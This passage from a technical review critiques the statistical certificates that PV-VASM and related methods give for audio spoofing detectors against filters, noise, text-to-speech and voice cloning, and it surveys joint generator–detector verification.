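Only some of the tested ranges differ from those in training, although Kushnir and colleagues write that they differ in general. The low-pass and high-pass filter ranges don't overlap with the training ranges, and the tested ranges for pitch and speed are somewhat wider. The wide ranges for gain and band-pass filtering are identical to the training ranges. The room recordings used in training and testing also come from the same collection, so the reverberation certificates don't show how the detector handles rooms from elsewhere.

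Training the detector on a range of settings did not ensure certificates for that range. Its worst result in the table is for the wide band-pass range, which it had seen in training, yet it did very well on low-pass cut-offs it had never seen. The severity of the settings seems to matter more. At the extremes of the wide band-pass range, a filter with a relative width of 0.5 passes only 150 to 250 Hz when centred on 200 Hz, and when centred on 4,000 Hz it passes 3,000 to 5,000 Hz and weakens most of the voice. The wide range for the centre frequency is the default in audiomentations' *BandPassFilter*, so it does not describe any particular use of a detector.

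The library's documentation compares the filter's effect to old telephone audio, which mostly carried about 300 to 3,400 Hz. That band has a centre of 1,850 Hz and a relative width of 1.68. It lies outside the narrow range, where the detector did well, and inside the wide one, where almost no recording could be certified. A bank interested in phone calls would therefore learn little from either result. It would need a test with settings close to the telephone band, and that test would be easy to run.

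Extending the gain from +10 to +20 dB lowered PCA by more than nine percentage points. A gain of 20 dB multiplies each sample by ten, so clipping is a likely cause, although Kushnir and colleagues do not say whether their recordings clipped.

The result for the combined change is hard to interpret because Gaussian noise was not tested alone. Gain and low-pass filtering each cause very little loss separately, so most of the loss must come from the noise or from the combination. For speech at an RMS level of 0.1, with the changes applied in the order listed, the SNR ranges from roughly 30 dB down to about 0 dB, where the noise is as loud as the voice.

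The background noise is fairly mild. The speech is always at least 15 dB louder than the noise, while the usage example for audiomentations' *AddBackgroundNoise* goes down to 3 dB. Even so, fewer than half of the recordings were certified.

None of these tests covers MP3 or any other codec, although the training included codecs and a tester can draw random bitrates as easily as random cut-offs. Kushnir and colleagues also do not report results for real and fake speech separately. If noise made the detector label everything as spoof, all the fakes could be certified and none of the real recordings, and PCA would be about 50%. The result for background noise is not far from that, but the published figures are not enough to tell whether this happened.

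### Two ways to miss a certificate

A recording can fail because its bound A(x) is too high or because p is too high, meaning the estimate behind the bound is too uncertain. PCA combines these two causes, but the averages that Kushnir and colleagues report partly separate them.

For pitch shifting, p averaged 4.6·10⁻¹¹ over the 300 recordings. If any recording had exceeded the limit of 5·10⁻⁷, the average would have been at least 1.7·10⁻⁹. So all 113 recordings without a certificate at ε = 0.05 failed because their bounds were too high. Those bounds must have averaged at least 0.84, which is almost no guarantee. The detector probably made frequent mistakes on these recordings when their pitch changed.

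Background noise is different, with an average p of 0.18. Since no p can exceed 1, at least 55 of the 300 recordings were over the limit, and no bound would have been low enough for them. The average bound was only 0.094. Taken at face value, this means the detector was right on at least 90% of the noisy copies, even though only 46% of recordings were certified. The gap is wider for reverberation, where the average bound was 0.25 and the PCA was 11%. A low PCA therefore does not imply that a detector usually fails.

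A recording can fail to get a certificate even if the detector classifies every noisy copy correctly. Suppose 99% of the copies score 1.0 and the other 1% score 0.6. Because the detector is right about all of them, PV-VASM chooses t = −50. Each copy that scores 0.6 then counts about 500 million times as much as one that scores 1.0, so the 1% determine nearly the whole average. The bound is only about 0.00012, but c is almost 10, and p is 0.15 with 20 batches of 1,000, which is about 300,000 times the limit.

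With t = −8, the same recording would have a c of 1.9, a p far below the limit, and a bound of about 0.03, which is low enough for a certificate at ε = 0.05. PV-VASM does not select this t because it chooses t only to minimize the bound and checks p afterwards. A wider search range for t, which Kushnir and colleagues expect to improve their results, would not help here.

Some of the background noises probably produce this pattern, since a few may disturb the detector much more than the rest. A smaller δ would also help. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 makes (1 − δ)² 25 times as large, so six batches of 1,000 would be enough for values of c up to 4.9. The bound would be twice the largest batch mean instead of 11% above it, but doubling a bound of 0.00012 doesn't matter if it only needs to be below 0.05. Kushnir and colleagues used δ = 0.5 in several tests on speech generators, but not for background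 noise.

They acknowledge that it can be hard to tell an overly conservative bound from a fragile detector. Reporting how many recordings failed each condition would help and would require no further computation.

### Dividing the draws into batches

The next table shows six ways to divide a total of 20,000 altered copies per recording for the low-pass filter. The third column lists the largest c for which p stays below 5·10⁻⁷, calculated from the formula with δ = 0.9. The last two columns list the averages that Kushnir and colleagues measured.

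| Draws per batch (n) | Batches (k) | Largest c allowed | Average bound | Average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0047 | 5.2·10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.0047 | 3.1·10⁻⁵ |
| 5,000 | 4 | 1.17 | 0.0047 | 7.2·10⁻⁷ |
| 2,000 | 10 | 2.47 | 0.0048 | 1.8·10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 | 20 | 3.06 | 0.0048 | 2.0·10⁻¹¹ |
| 500 | 40 | 3.38 | 0.0049 | 8.3·10⁻¹³ |

With a single batch, p falls only in proportion to the number of draws, so a certificate requires weights that barely vary. Each additional batch multiplies the probabilities, so p falls much faster. The improvement slows as the batches get smaller, and c cannot exceed 3.7 however finely the tester divides 20,000 draws.

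More batches can also raise the bound, because the mean of a small batch varies more and PV-VASM always takes the largest. The effect is tiny for the low-pass filter, but it can be serious when a detector makes rare and confident mistakes. Suppose one copy out of 20,000 scores 0 and all the others score 1. The batch with the mistake determines the bound, which is 0.016 with one batch, 0.070 with batches of 1,000, and 0.099 with batches of 500. In the last two cases, that one mistake rules out a certificate at a tolerance of 5%.

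This may explain an exception for background noise. At ε = 0.05, Kushnir and colleagues certified 46.0% of recordings with six batches of 1,000 but 43.0% with 12 batches of 500, even though using more batches allows a higher c. They generally recommend favouring more batches, and a single batch gave the worst PCA in all their comparisons.

Increasing the total number of draws mainly lowers p. For the low-pass filter, four batches of 500 draws gave an average bound of 0.0047, the same as the best result from 20,000 draws. But the average p was 1.3·10⁻³, which was above the limit, and batches of 500 only brought it below the limit at 10,000 total draws.

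## Does the sampling-based bound hold as stated?

PV-VASM's bound holds if the tester already knows how much the weights vary. In practice the tester has to estimate this from the sample, and the certificates can then be false far more often than α allows. This leaves the certificates at a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ unproven, although a simple count of failures supports most of the looser ones. Nobody seems to have published this objection to PV-VASM or CC-Cert, so the calculations below are original except where a source is cited.

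### What a clean sample can prove

The earlier calculation with 688 filter settings works for any clean sample, meaning one in which the detector is right on all m draws. Solving (1 − q)^m = α for the failure rate q gives the upper limit:

q ≤ 1 − α^(1/m).

Kushnir and colleagues mostly used m = 20,000 and α = 10⁻⁶. Then α^(1/m) = e^(−13.816/20,000) = 0.99931, and the limit is 6.9·10⁻⁴, or about one failure in 1,450. Solving the same formula for m gives the number of clean draws that each tolerance requires:

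| Tolerance ε | Clean draws needed at α = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 270 |
| 0.01 | 1,375 |
| 10⁻³ | 13,809 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.38 million |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 138 billion |

A sample of 20,000 is therefore enough for 10⁻³ but about 69 times too small for 10⁻⁵, the strictest tolerance in the published results.

PV-VASM uses the scores as well as the number of failures, but high scores alone can't make up for the missing draws. Suppose one detector gets every setting right, and a second gives the same scores except on a random 10⁻⁵ of the settings, where it fails. The probability that 20,000 draws miss all of those settings is 0.99999^20,000, or 82%, and the two detectors then produce the same scores. Any procedure that reliably certifies the first detector at 10⁻⁵ will therefore falsely certify the second about 82% of the time, whatever formula it applies to the scores.

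Without an additional assumption about the detector, the number of draws has to grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) verify networks that locate objects in photographs, and their guarantees require only independent draws from a fixed distribution. The first step of their method bounds how far the network's outputs move. At ε = 10⁻⁵ and α = 10⁻⁶, that step alone would require about 5.2 million draws under their formula.

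### A detector that fails once in 10,000 times

PV-VASM's extra assumption is implicit in its estimate of c, the coefficient of variation of the weights. If the correct class for some recording scores 0 with probability 10⁻⁴ and 1 otherwise, the failure rate is 10⁻⁴, so a certificate at ε = 10⁻⁵ would be false.

At t = −50, a failure has weight e²⁵ = 7.2·10¹⁰ and a success has weight e⁻²⁵ = 1.4·10⁻¹¹. The failures are rare, but they determine the average weight, which is 10⁻⁴ × 7.2·10¹⁰ = 7.2·10⁶. The true c is √((1 − q)/q), or about 100.

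The tester now draws 20 batches of 1,000. The probability that no draw is a failure is 0.9999^20,000 = 13.5%. In that case all weights are identical, and PV-VASM chooses t = −50 because that value gives the lowest bound.

| Quantity at t = −50 | True value | Value from a clean sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 7.2·10⁶ | 1.4·10⁻¹¹ |
| Coefficient of variation, c | 100 | 0 |
| Probability p that the bound is too low, with δ = 0.9 | At most 0.98 | 0 |

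The clean sample gives a bound of 1.5·10⁻¹¹, so PV-VASM issues the false certificate. This happens 13.5% of the time, about 135,000 times as often as α = 10⁻⁶ allows. With the true c, the theorem gives p = 0.98 and the recording would get no certificate, so the error does not come from the theorem.

The example still works if the good scores are not all exactly 1. If they are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, a clean sample has a c of about 1.24. McKay's formula raises that to about 1.33, p is about 3·10⁻¹⁷, and the recording still passes easily.

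How likely such rare failures are depends on the transformation. For the low-pass filter, Kushnir and colleagues drew the cut-off from a range 500 Hz wide. A failure rate between 10⁻⁵ and 6.9·10⁻⁴ would mean that the detector fails only on cut-offs that together span 0.005 to 0.35 Hz. This would be surprising, because moving the cut-off by a fraction of a hertz hardly changes the sound. The claim for the low-pass filter may well be true, but the reason to believe it is the filter's smoothness, which PV-VASM's proof does not use. Rare failures are a greater concern with background noise, because each draw picks a noise from a collection, and one unusual sound at the wrong moment could fool a detector that handles all the others.

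### Other ways to estimate the variation

Forkman (2009), in *Estimator and Tests for Common Coefficients of Variation in Normal Distributions*, explains why McKay's approximation requires a c below 1/3. A quantity that is always positive can be roughly normal only if its average is at least about three standard deviations above zero. The weights in the example are always positive, and their c is 300 times this limit. Forkman's simulations of a related test used normal data and a significance level of 5%, whereas PV-VASM needs the approximation to hold at error levels below one in a million.

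With 20,000 draws and α = 10⁻⁶, the formula has no finite upper limit once the sample value exceeds about 4.4, because the expression under the square root becomes negative. A programmer can easily check for that. A clean sample is the dangerous case because its value and upper limit are both near 0, with nothing to indicate a problem.

Kushnir and colleagues cite Payton's *Confidence Intervals for the Coefficient of Variation* (1996) for their interval. Payton models the data with a gamma distribution, which allows for skew. But a gamma distribution fitted to weights around 10⁻¹¹ would assign almost no probability to a weight of 7·10¹⁰, so it would miss the rare failures too.

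For large values of c, Kushnir and colleagues suggest the bootstrap, a resampling method that draws many new samples from the observed one and measures how much the estimate varies among them. This can help when the observed sample contains a few failures. If it contains none, the new samples contain none either, and in the example every one of them gives c = 0.

In CC-Cert, the assumption by Pautov and colleagues that c is about 1 does much of the work. Every failure has a weight above 1, so the average squared weight is at least q. By the definition of c, the average squared weight is also (1 + c²)μ², where μ is the average weight. Therefore

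q ≤ (1 + c²)μ².

With c = 1 and μ = 10⁻⁵, the failure rate can be at most 2·10⁻¹⁰. Assuming c = 1 rules out rare failures with large weights before the tester draws any samples.

Two of their own results may cast doubt on the bound. For changes of scale and brightness together, they certified 10.4% of a set of small photographs at a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, although the classifier was right at every setting on their test grid for only 10.2%. For handwritten digits, the figures were 13.4% and 13.0%. If both percentages refer to the same 500 images, at least one photograph and two digits had a certified failure rate below one in ten billion despite a known failure. Both findings can be true, because a single grid point has a probability of zero, but a classifier that fails at one setting usually fails at neighbouring ones as well.

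### Choosing t after seeing the scores

The Chernoff inequality and the argument about batches both apply to a value of t fixed in advance. PV-VASM instead tries a range of values on the same draws and keeps the one that gives the lowest bound, so the bound may be low partly by chance. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, describe the same problem in tuning AI models, where a setting may look best on a data set because of chance variation in the data.

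In the example above, the choice of t makes the error much worse. A sample with one failure gives a t of about −7, while a clean sample gives −50. If the tester had fixed t at −7 beforehand, the clean sample would have given a bound of e^(−3.5)/0.9 = 0.034, which holds.

One fix is to choose t on a separate sample and compute the bound on fresh draws. In the example, a false certificate at 10⁻⁵ then requires two clean samples of 20,000 in a row, which happens with probability 0.135² = 1.8%. This is much better, but still 18,000 times α. The separate sample makes the choice of t valid but doesn't solve the problem with c.

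The other repair is to choose J values of t in advance and give each an error level of α/J. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the J statements is false is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities, which is at most α. Farzaneh and Simeone recommend this kind of correction, testing every candidate on a finite list and controlling the error over the whole list.

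Pautov and colleagues try 500 values of t. With a list of that length, the limit on p would fall from 5·10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹. With 20 batches of 1,000, the largest c that PV-VASM could handle would then fall from 3.1 to 2.3. Using 29 batches would keep it at 3.1. The estimate of c needs the same correction. This repair takes little computation, but it also does not account for failures that never appear in the sample.

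### How loose the bound is

When failures do appear, PV-VASM's bound tends to be much too high rather than too low, even if the tester knows the true average weight and can choose the best t.

Take a detector whose scores are always 0 or 1, and let s = e^(−t/2). A failure has weight s and a success has weight 1/s, so the average weight is

q·s + (1 − q)/s.

For q below 1/2, this is smallest at s = √((1 − q)/q), where it equals

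2√(q(1 − q)).

For a detector with a failure rate of q = 1%, the best s is 9.95, which corresponds to t = −4.6, and the bound is 2√0.0099 = 0.199, or about 20%.

The obvious alternative is to count failures. If x of the m draws are failures, the exact upper limit, known as the Clopper–Pearson limit, is the value of q at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly α:

Σ C(m, i) qⁱ (1 − q)^(m−i) = α, summed over i from 0 to x.

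With x = 0, this reduces to the earlier formula for a clean sample. The table compares the two methods for a detector with scores of 0 or 1. The values in the counting column are for 20,000 draws, α = 10⁻⁶ and a sample whose failure rate equals the true rate.

| True failure rate | Best possible Chernoff bound | Exact limit from counting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 11.0% |
| 1% | 19.9% | 1.4% |
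| 0.1% | 6.3% | 0.25% |
| 0.01% | 2.0% | 0.10% |

The Chernoff column favors PV-VASM because it leaves out the sampling error and the division by δ. Even so, the bound falls below 5% only if the detector fails less than once in 1,600 times. The actual procedure behaves even more strangely with such a detector, because a single failure in 20,000 draws rules out a certificate at 5%, as in the earlier example, while a sample with no failures gives one at 10⁻⁵.

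Chernoff bounds nevertheless have a reputation for being tight. *Improving Pearson's chi-squared test* (2023) traces this to Cramér's theorem, which concerns the average of many independent draws. As the number of draws grows, the logarithm of the true probability, divided by that number, approaches the same quantity computed from the Chernoff bound. PV-VASM applies the bound to the score of a single altered copy, not to an average.

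The bound is better if the detector fails only narrowly. If failures score 0.45 instead of 0, and successes still score 1, a failure rate of 1% gives a best bound of 2.1%. But the tested detector's scores are probably mostly close to 0 or 1, in which case many of its failures may score near 0.

### Recounting the published certificates

Counting failures also shows which of the published certificates can be valid. One failure in a batch of 1,000 raises the batch mean above 0.001, because every failure has a weight above 1. Dividing by 0.9 then raises the bound above 0.0011. A recording with a bound below 0.001 therefore had no failures in any of its 20 batches.

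Counting alone shows that the failure rate for that recording is below 6.9·10⁻⁴ at α = 10⁻⁶. This bound doesn't depend on c or the choice of t, so neither problem affects it. The published shares of recordings certified at 10⁻³ are therefore sound for the transformations tested with 20,000 draws. These shares include 98.3% for the low-pass filter, 82.3% for time stretching, 61.3% for pitch shifting and 8.3% for reverberation.

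The certificates at 10⁻⁵ also imply clean samples, but they prove only the same 6.9·10⁻⁴. Their stated tolerance is 69 times too strict.

At a tolerance of 5%, a certified recording may have failed up to 44 times in each batch, or 880 times in 20,000 draws. The exact upper limit on the failure rate is then 5.1%, so these certificates need only a slight correction. For background noise, Kushnir and colleagues used only 6,000 draws in their main test. With no failures in 6,000 draws, the upper limit is 0.23%, and a 5% certificate has to be corrected to 5.8%.

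A full recount would require only the number of failures for each recording, with no further runs of the detector. It might also certify many recordings that PV-VASM rejects, such as the earlier example in which 99% of the altered copies score 1.0 and the rest score 0.6. Counting certifies that recording at 0.069% because none of its copies fails.

Pautov and colleagues report that CC-Cert has an advantage over counting, but that advantage depends on their assumption about c. Without that assumption, a clean sample of 6,000 draws cannot support their certificates at 10⁻¹⁰.

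*PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022), a later method for image classifiers, does use counting. Zhang and colleagues object that CC-Cert and similar methods need assumptions about the network or the distribution of its inputs. This is the closest published criticism, although they don't identify c as the problem. They also say these methods only handle small changes to individual pixels, which is wrong for CC-Cert, since Pautov and colleagues tested it on rotation and scaling.

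PRoA records whether each altered image passes and keeps drawing until it can decide. Its guarantee relies on an inequality that holds even when the number of draws isn't fixed in advance. When failures are rare, this method needs many more draws than an exact count with a fixed sample size. At a tolerance of 5% and an error level of 10⁻¹⁰, PRoA's formula requires about 6,900 draws without a failure, compared with 449 for the exact count. At a tolerance of 10⁻³ and an error level of 10⁻⁶, it would require about 12.5 million instead of 13,809. PRoA also uses CC-Cert's test based on half the gap between the top two classes, so it can count correct decisions as failures.

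### What the scores could still add

A tester could use the scores to justify claims of much smaller failure rates if there were good reason to assume a particular shape for their distribution. Suppose the log-odds of the correct class, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other class's, follow a normal curve with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The detector fails when the log-odds fall below 0, which is 5.3 standard deviations below the average and has a probability of about 5·10⁻⁸. A few thousand draws would be enough to estimate the average and standard deviation fairly well.

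20,000 draws typically reach only about four standard deviations from the average, which is not enough to confirm that the curve keeps its shape further out. Assuming that it does might be defensible for a smooth change with one setting, such as a filter, but would be hard to justify for background noise, which includes very different sounds.

Scores can also guide a search for failures. Zhang and colleagues mention multi-level splitting, which estimates the probability of very rare failures. It starts with random settings, keeps those with the lowest scores, draws new settings near them, and repeats this until some scores fall below the threshold. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives an estimate of the failure rate. Liu and colleagues warn that estimates of this kind "may miss rare cases". The search works well if scores decline gradually towards a failure, but nearby scores can't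 guide it to a confident mistake surrounded by confident correct decisions.

The reverberation test does not need sampling, because each draw picks one room recording from a finite collection with equal probability. A tester can apply every recording once and get the exact failure rate for that collection, without a bound or an error level.

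## How can a detector be certified against a speech generator?

A tester can apply every room recording in a finite collection, but a speech generator can produce too many combinations of sentence and voice to test them all. The tester can instead sample the generator's output, as Kushnir and colleagues do, or treat the generator and the detector as a single network and verify it over a whole range of the generator's inputs. Researchers have used the second approach for images but apparently not yet for speech.

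### One distribution or one speaker

For text-to-speech, the certificate describes a distribution of audio. The tester defines this distribution by choosing a source of texts, a set of voices and how often each occurs, and a range for settings such as speaking rate. PV-VASM sets Z to the probability of "spoof" and otherwise computes the same bound as for a filter.

The result is a single bound for everything the generator produces under those choices. PCA is a share of recordings for audio transformations, but here it is either yes or no. A detector can get a yes and still have a serious weakness. Suppose a generator has 50 voices, all equally frequent, and the detector catches 49 of them every time but always misses the last. The failure rate is 2%, so a certificate that it is at most 5% would be correct, yet an attacker who picks the missed voice would always succeed.

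Kushnir and colleagues took their texts mainly from Mozilla Common Voice, a public collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. They do not state how they chose voices, speaking rates or languages, so nobody else can fully reconstruct the distribution their bounds apply to.

Voice cloning has one more input, the reference recording x_ref of the target speaker. If the tester keeps it fixed and varies only the text t and the settings θ, the failure rate concerns one speaker:

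q(x_ref) = P[h(g(t, x_ref, θ)) = bona fide].

A limit on this rate is a speaker-level certificate. If the tester also draws the reference recordings at random from a population, the result is a distribution-level certificate, which limits the average of q(x_ref) over all speakers. An average of 1% could mean that 1% of each bank customer's voice clones pass the detector, or that all clones of one customer in 100 pass and no others do.

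In both cases the required answer for a clone is "spoof", whether the reference is bona fide or itself a fake.

A distribution-level certificate for cloning requires many speakers as well as many clones. Suppose the detector misses every clone of 1% of speakers and catches all others, and the tester makes 100 clones of each of 50 randomly chosen speakers. The probability that the sample includes none of the speakers the detector misses is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, and in that case the detector catches all 5,000 clones. Treating those clones as independent draws would give an upper limit of 0.18% on the failure rate at α = 10⁻⁴, although the true rate is 1%. Drawing a new speaker at random for every clone avoids this error, and 917 speakers without a miss are then enough to certify a failure rate below 1% at the same α.

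### Six text-to-speech systems

Kushnir and colleagues tested four open-source generators (Vosk, Silero, CosyVoice and F5) and two commercial ones (ElevenLabs and Finevoice). For each generator, they fine-tuned the detector on 10% of the recordings and used the other 90% for verification. If the draws in the table make up the whole verification set, the fine-tuning set ranged from about 330 recordings for ElevenLabs to 22,000 for F5.

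| Generator | Batches × recordings per batch | δ | Bound before fine-tuning | p before | Bound after fine-tuning | p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vosk | 26 × 5,000 | 0.75 | 13.5% | 3.4·10⁻¹⁷ | 6.9% | 8.1·10⁻⁷ |
| Silero | 20 × 650 | 0.5 | 50.3% | 6.1·10⁻²¹ | 5.8% | 1.6·10⁻⁵ |
| CosyVoice | 40 × 500 | 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.4·10⁻⁸ | 26.6% | 3.2·10⁻⁴ |
| F5 | 20 × 10,000 | 0.9 | 40.2% | 2.6·10⁻²⁵ | 23.2% | 1.7·10⁻¹⁶ |
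| ElevenLabs | 6 × 500 | 0.5 | 33.1% | 3.0·10⁻⁵ | 20.0% | 3.9·10⁻³ |
| Finevoice | 25 × 200 | 0.5 | 14.5% | 3.8·10⁻⁷ | 7.2% | 1.7·10⁻⁵ |

Fine-tuning lowered every bound, almost ninefold for Silero and by a factor of 1.7 to 2 for the others. But a certificate at α = 10⁻⁶ also requires p to be below 5·10⁻⁷. Every generator except ElevenLabs met that limit before fine-tuning, and only F5 did afterwards. By the paper's own rule, the improved detector therefore lost four of its five certificates, which Kushnir and colleagues do not point out.

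This happens because p depends on c, the coefficient of variation of the weights, and c tends to rise as failures become rarer. For a detector whose scores are always 0 or 1, with the best choice of t,

c² = 1 / (4q(1 − q)) − 1.

A failure rate of 1% gives c = 4.9, and a rate of 0.1% gives c = 15.8. The published values of p imply that the c Kushnir and colleagues used rose for all six generators, for example from 9.7 to 20.9 for Vosk. A tester who improves a detector therefore has to draw more recordings to certify it, or accept a smaller δ.

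For most of the generators, the second remedy would have required only a small change in δ. A slightly smaller δ brings Vosk's p under the limit and leaves the bound at 6.9%. The same change gives bounds of 7.3% for Silero, 8.9% for Finevoice and 27.8% for CosyVoice. These figures only show how close each test came to meeting the limit, because the tester should fix δ before seeing the scores. For ElevenLabs, no δ is small enough with 3,000 recordings in six batches. If c stayed the same, 16 batches of 500 would be enough at δ = 0.5, but the tester would have to buy 8,000 recordings from the service instead of 3,000.

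All of this assumes that the estimates of c are accurate, which may be too optimistic when failures are rare. Someone willing to accept a higher error level could also use the published bounds unchanged, with an error of about 1.3 in a million for Vosk but roughly 0.4% for ElevenLabs.

### What the bounds do not show

The table can't be used to rank the generators by how dangerous they are, because PV-VASM divides the largest batch mean by δ, and δ differs between generators. Dividing by δ makes the bound 11% larger than the largest batch mean for F5 and CosyVoice, a third larger for Vosk, and 100% larger for the other three. Before fine-tuning, Silero and CosyVoice have almost the same bound, but their largest batch means are 25% and 47%. Vosk has a lower bound than Finevoice but a higher largest batch mean (10.1% against 7.2%). The different batch sizes also affect the bounds.

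Even for one generator, the outcome can depend on the batch size and α. Kushnir and colleagues also tried to certify the original detector against Vosk at a tolerance of 10%, using the same 130,000 recordings with δ = 0.9. The detector passed for only a few combinations of the two settings. Larger batches lowered the bound but raised p.

A bound can also be weak when the failure rate is low. If all scores were 0 or 1, setting the earlier formula for the best possible bound, 2√(q(1 − q)), equal to the largest batch mean would give the failure rate q. For Vosk before fine-tuning, that mean was 0.1014, so the failure rate would be about 0.26%, although the stated bound is 13.5%. For F5 after fine-tuning, the failure rate would be about 1.1%, with a stated bound of 23.2%. At those rates, counting failures would have given upper limits of roughly 0.33% and 1.2%.

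These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because the published results do not include the distribution of scores. A detector with many scores close to 0.5 could have the same bounds but a quite different failure rate. The number of failures would resolve this uncertainty, and Kushnir and colleagues must have had that number.

Kushnir and colleagues conclude that generators are harder to verify against than audio transformations. That may be right, but the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Suppose a detector is certain and correct on 99% of recordings and certain and wrong on the remaining 1%. If each recording has its own certificate, as in the tests of transformations, 99% can pass and the average bound is around 1%. If the recordings form one distribution, as in the tests of text-to-speech, the same mistakes produce a single bound of about 20%. Kushnir and colleagues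 also left out recordings that the detector misclassified before any transformation, but a generator's output is not filtered this way.

The paper gives no matching figures for real speech, before or after fine-tuning, so the lower bounds may be partly due to the detector becoming more likely to answer "spoof". The share of real recordings accepted at the same threshold of 1/2 would show whether this happened.

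### Two voice-cloning systems

For cloning, Kushnir and colleagues tested F5 and XTTS-v2, an open model from Coqui. They report the share of reference recordings with a certificate and the average bound, so the results are speaker-level. They used 5,000 clones per reference, δ = 0.5 and α = 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times the error level used for text-to-speech.

| Generator and detector | Certified at ε = 0.05 | At ε = 0.10 | At ε = 0.30 | Average bound | Average p |
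|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTTS-v2, before fine-tuning | 92% | 94% | 100% | 1.5% | 3.8·10⁻⁶ |
| XTTS-v2, after fine-tuning | 96% | 96% | 100% | 0.8% | 4.1·10⁻⁶ |
| F5, before fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 24% | 41.7% | 9.6·10⁻⁵ |
| F5, after fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 30% | 35.3% | 6.8·10⁻⁴ |

The paper does not give the number of references, but all the shares are multiples of 2%, which would fit 50. Even if 48 of 50 randomly sampled references were certified, the share of all speakers who could get such a certificate might be as low as 88%, at 95% confidence.

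The zeros for F5 don't necessarily mean that the detector misses many clones. With batches of 500 and δ = 0.5, one clone that scores 0 among 4,999 that score 1 gives a bound of 17.9%, which rules out a certificate at 10%. The average bound of 41.7% suggests more mistakes. If every score were 0 or 1, it would correspond to about five or six misses in the worst batch of 500, or 1.1%. Some references may also have failed because of p, whose average is above the limit of 5·10⁻⁵ in both F5 rows.

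The XTTS-v2 batches contained only 100 clones, so a single confident mistake would have given a bound of about 40%, but the bound for every reference was below 30%. The detector therefore probably made no confident mistakes on XTTS-v2 clones, and the gap between the two generators is real, even if the bounds exaggerate it.

Kushnir and colleagues say that fine-tuning raised PCA slightly less for XTTS-v2 than for F5 because the detector's original training data already contained some XTTS-v2 speech. But the comparison depends on the measure. At a tolerance of 30%, PCA for XTTS-v2 was already at its maximum before fine-tuning, while at 5% it rose four points for XTTS-v2 and not at all for F5. The average bound fell by almost half for XTTS-v2 and by 15% for F5.

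Earlier exposure could more plausibly explain why XTTS-v2 did so well initially. But it can't fully explain the contrast, because F5's average bound remained at 35% after the detector had trained on F5 output. The original training data also included DFADD, a collection of fakes from diffusion and flow-matching generators, and F5 is a flow-matching model. F5's clones may contain weaker traces of synthesis. Two generators and one detector are too few to separate the two explanations. Repeating the test with a detector trained without any XTTS-v2 speech would help.

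### Verifying both networks at once

Sampling always leaves some probability of error and cannot rule out rare failures. Verifying the generator and the detector as one network could avoid both problems, at least for a limited set of outputs.

The idea comes from image generators, many of which turn a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. As the vector moves, the picture changes gradually, for example by turning a head from left to right. This change can be a straight line in the latent space, even though no simple formula describes it in pixels. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) connects the generator's output to the classifier's input and follows the whole line through both.

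A layer that only multiplies by fixed weights and adds keeps a straight line straight. A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, bends the line wherever a value crosses zero, so the line becomes a chain of shorter straight pieces. Following every piece gives an exact answer, but the number of pieces can exhaust the computer's memory. The ApproxLine method therefore replaces runs of short pieces with boxes that enclose them, and tracks the boxes with ordinary intervals. It also records the share of the original line that each piece or box represents.

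In a small example from the paper, a box containing 60% of the line lies entirely on the correct side of the decision boundary, while the last piece, containing the other 40%, crosses it. The classifier is therefore right on at least 60% of the line. Like PV-VASM's result, this bounds a failure rate, but it has no error level because the calculation involves no randomness.

Mirman and colleagues tested ApproxLine on face photos of 64 × 64 pixels, using a generator and an attribute detector with about 99,000 neurons in total. For lines between pairs of photos, they calculated lower and upper bounds on how consistently the detector recognized attributes such as "bald" or "young". The bounds were less than 0.002 apart on average, after less than 30 seconds of computation. For one turning head, at least 32 of 40 attributes provably stayed the same along the entire line.

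Methods that enclose the whole line in one convex shape proved nothing, because such a shape also contains the pixel-by-pixel average of the two end pictures, which is not a realistic face. The average of two waveforms would similarly be two people talking at once. Sampling with 99.99% confidence often ran out of time, but Mirman and colleagues required an interval less than 0.002 wide. Only 917 draws without a failure would have been enough to show, at the same confidence, that a failure rate is below 1%.

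A straight line in latent space does not always represent the change the tester intends. A line between two views of a face may also pass through faces with a different gender or hairstyle. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) address this in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* with GCERT, which retrains the generator so that pictures change smoothly and identifies separate directions for separate attributes. They applied it to a network that decides whether two photos show the same person. The decision held for between 60.3% and 69.7% of the changes when GCERT changed the eyes or added glasses, and for at least 97.6% when it turned the head.

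GCERT retrains the generator, which would be a drawback for spoofing detection. An attacker uses the generator as released, and a proof about the retrained version does not apply to the released one.

Speech would be easier in another respect. For images, the generator usually stands in for something in the real world, such as rain on a road, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee can only be as good as the generator in the specification. In spoofing detection, the generator is itself the threat, so a tester who has the attacker's exact model doesn't need it to be realistic.

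### What stands in the way for speech

No published work seems to have verified a speech generator and a spoofing detector together. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) concerns only classifiers, and Yuan and colleagues mention audio only as a possible extension of GCERT. Work on joint verification has continued outside audio, including *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which joins an image decoder to a network that steers a car.

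*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows the current reach of such methods. One benchmark joins a generator of road scenes to a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters, but they take only five numbers as input, each restricted to a small range, and the images are at most 64 × 64 pixels. None of the benchmarks the report describes contains a speech generator.

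The first obstacle to using ApproxLine and GCERT for speech is that they need access to every layer of the generator, which rules out private models such as those of ElevenLabs and Finevoice.

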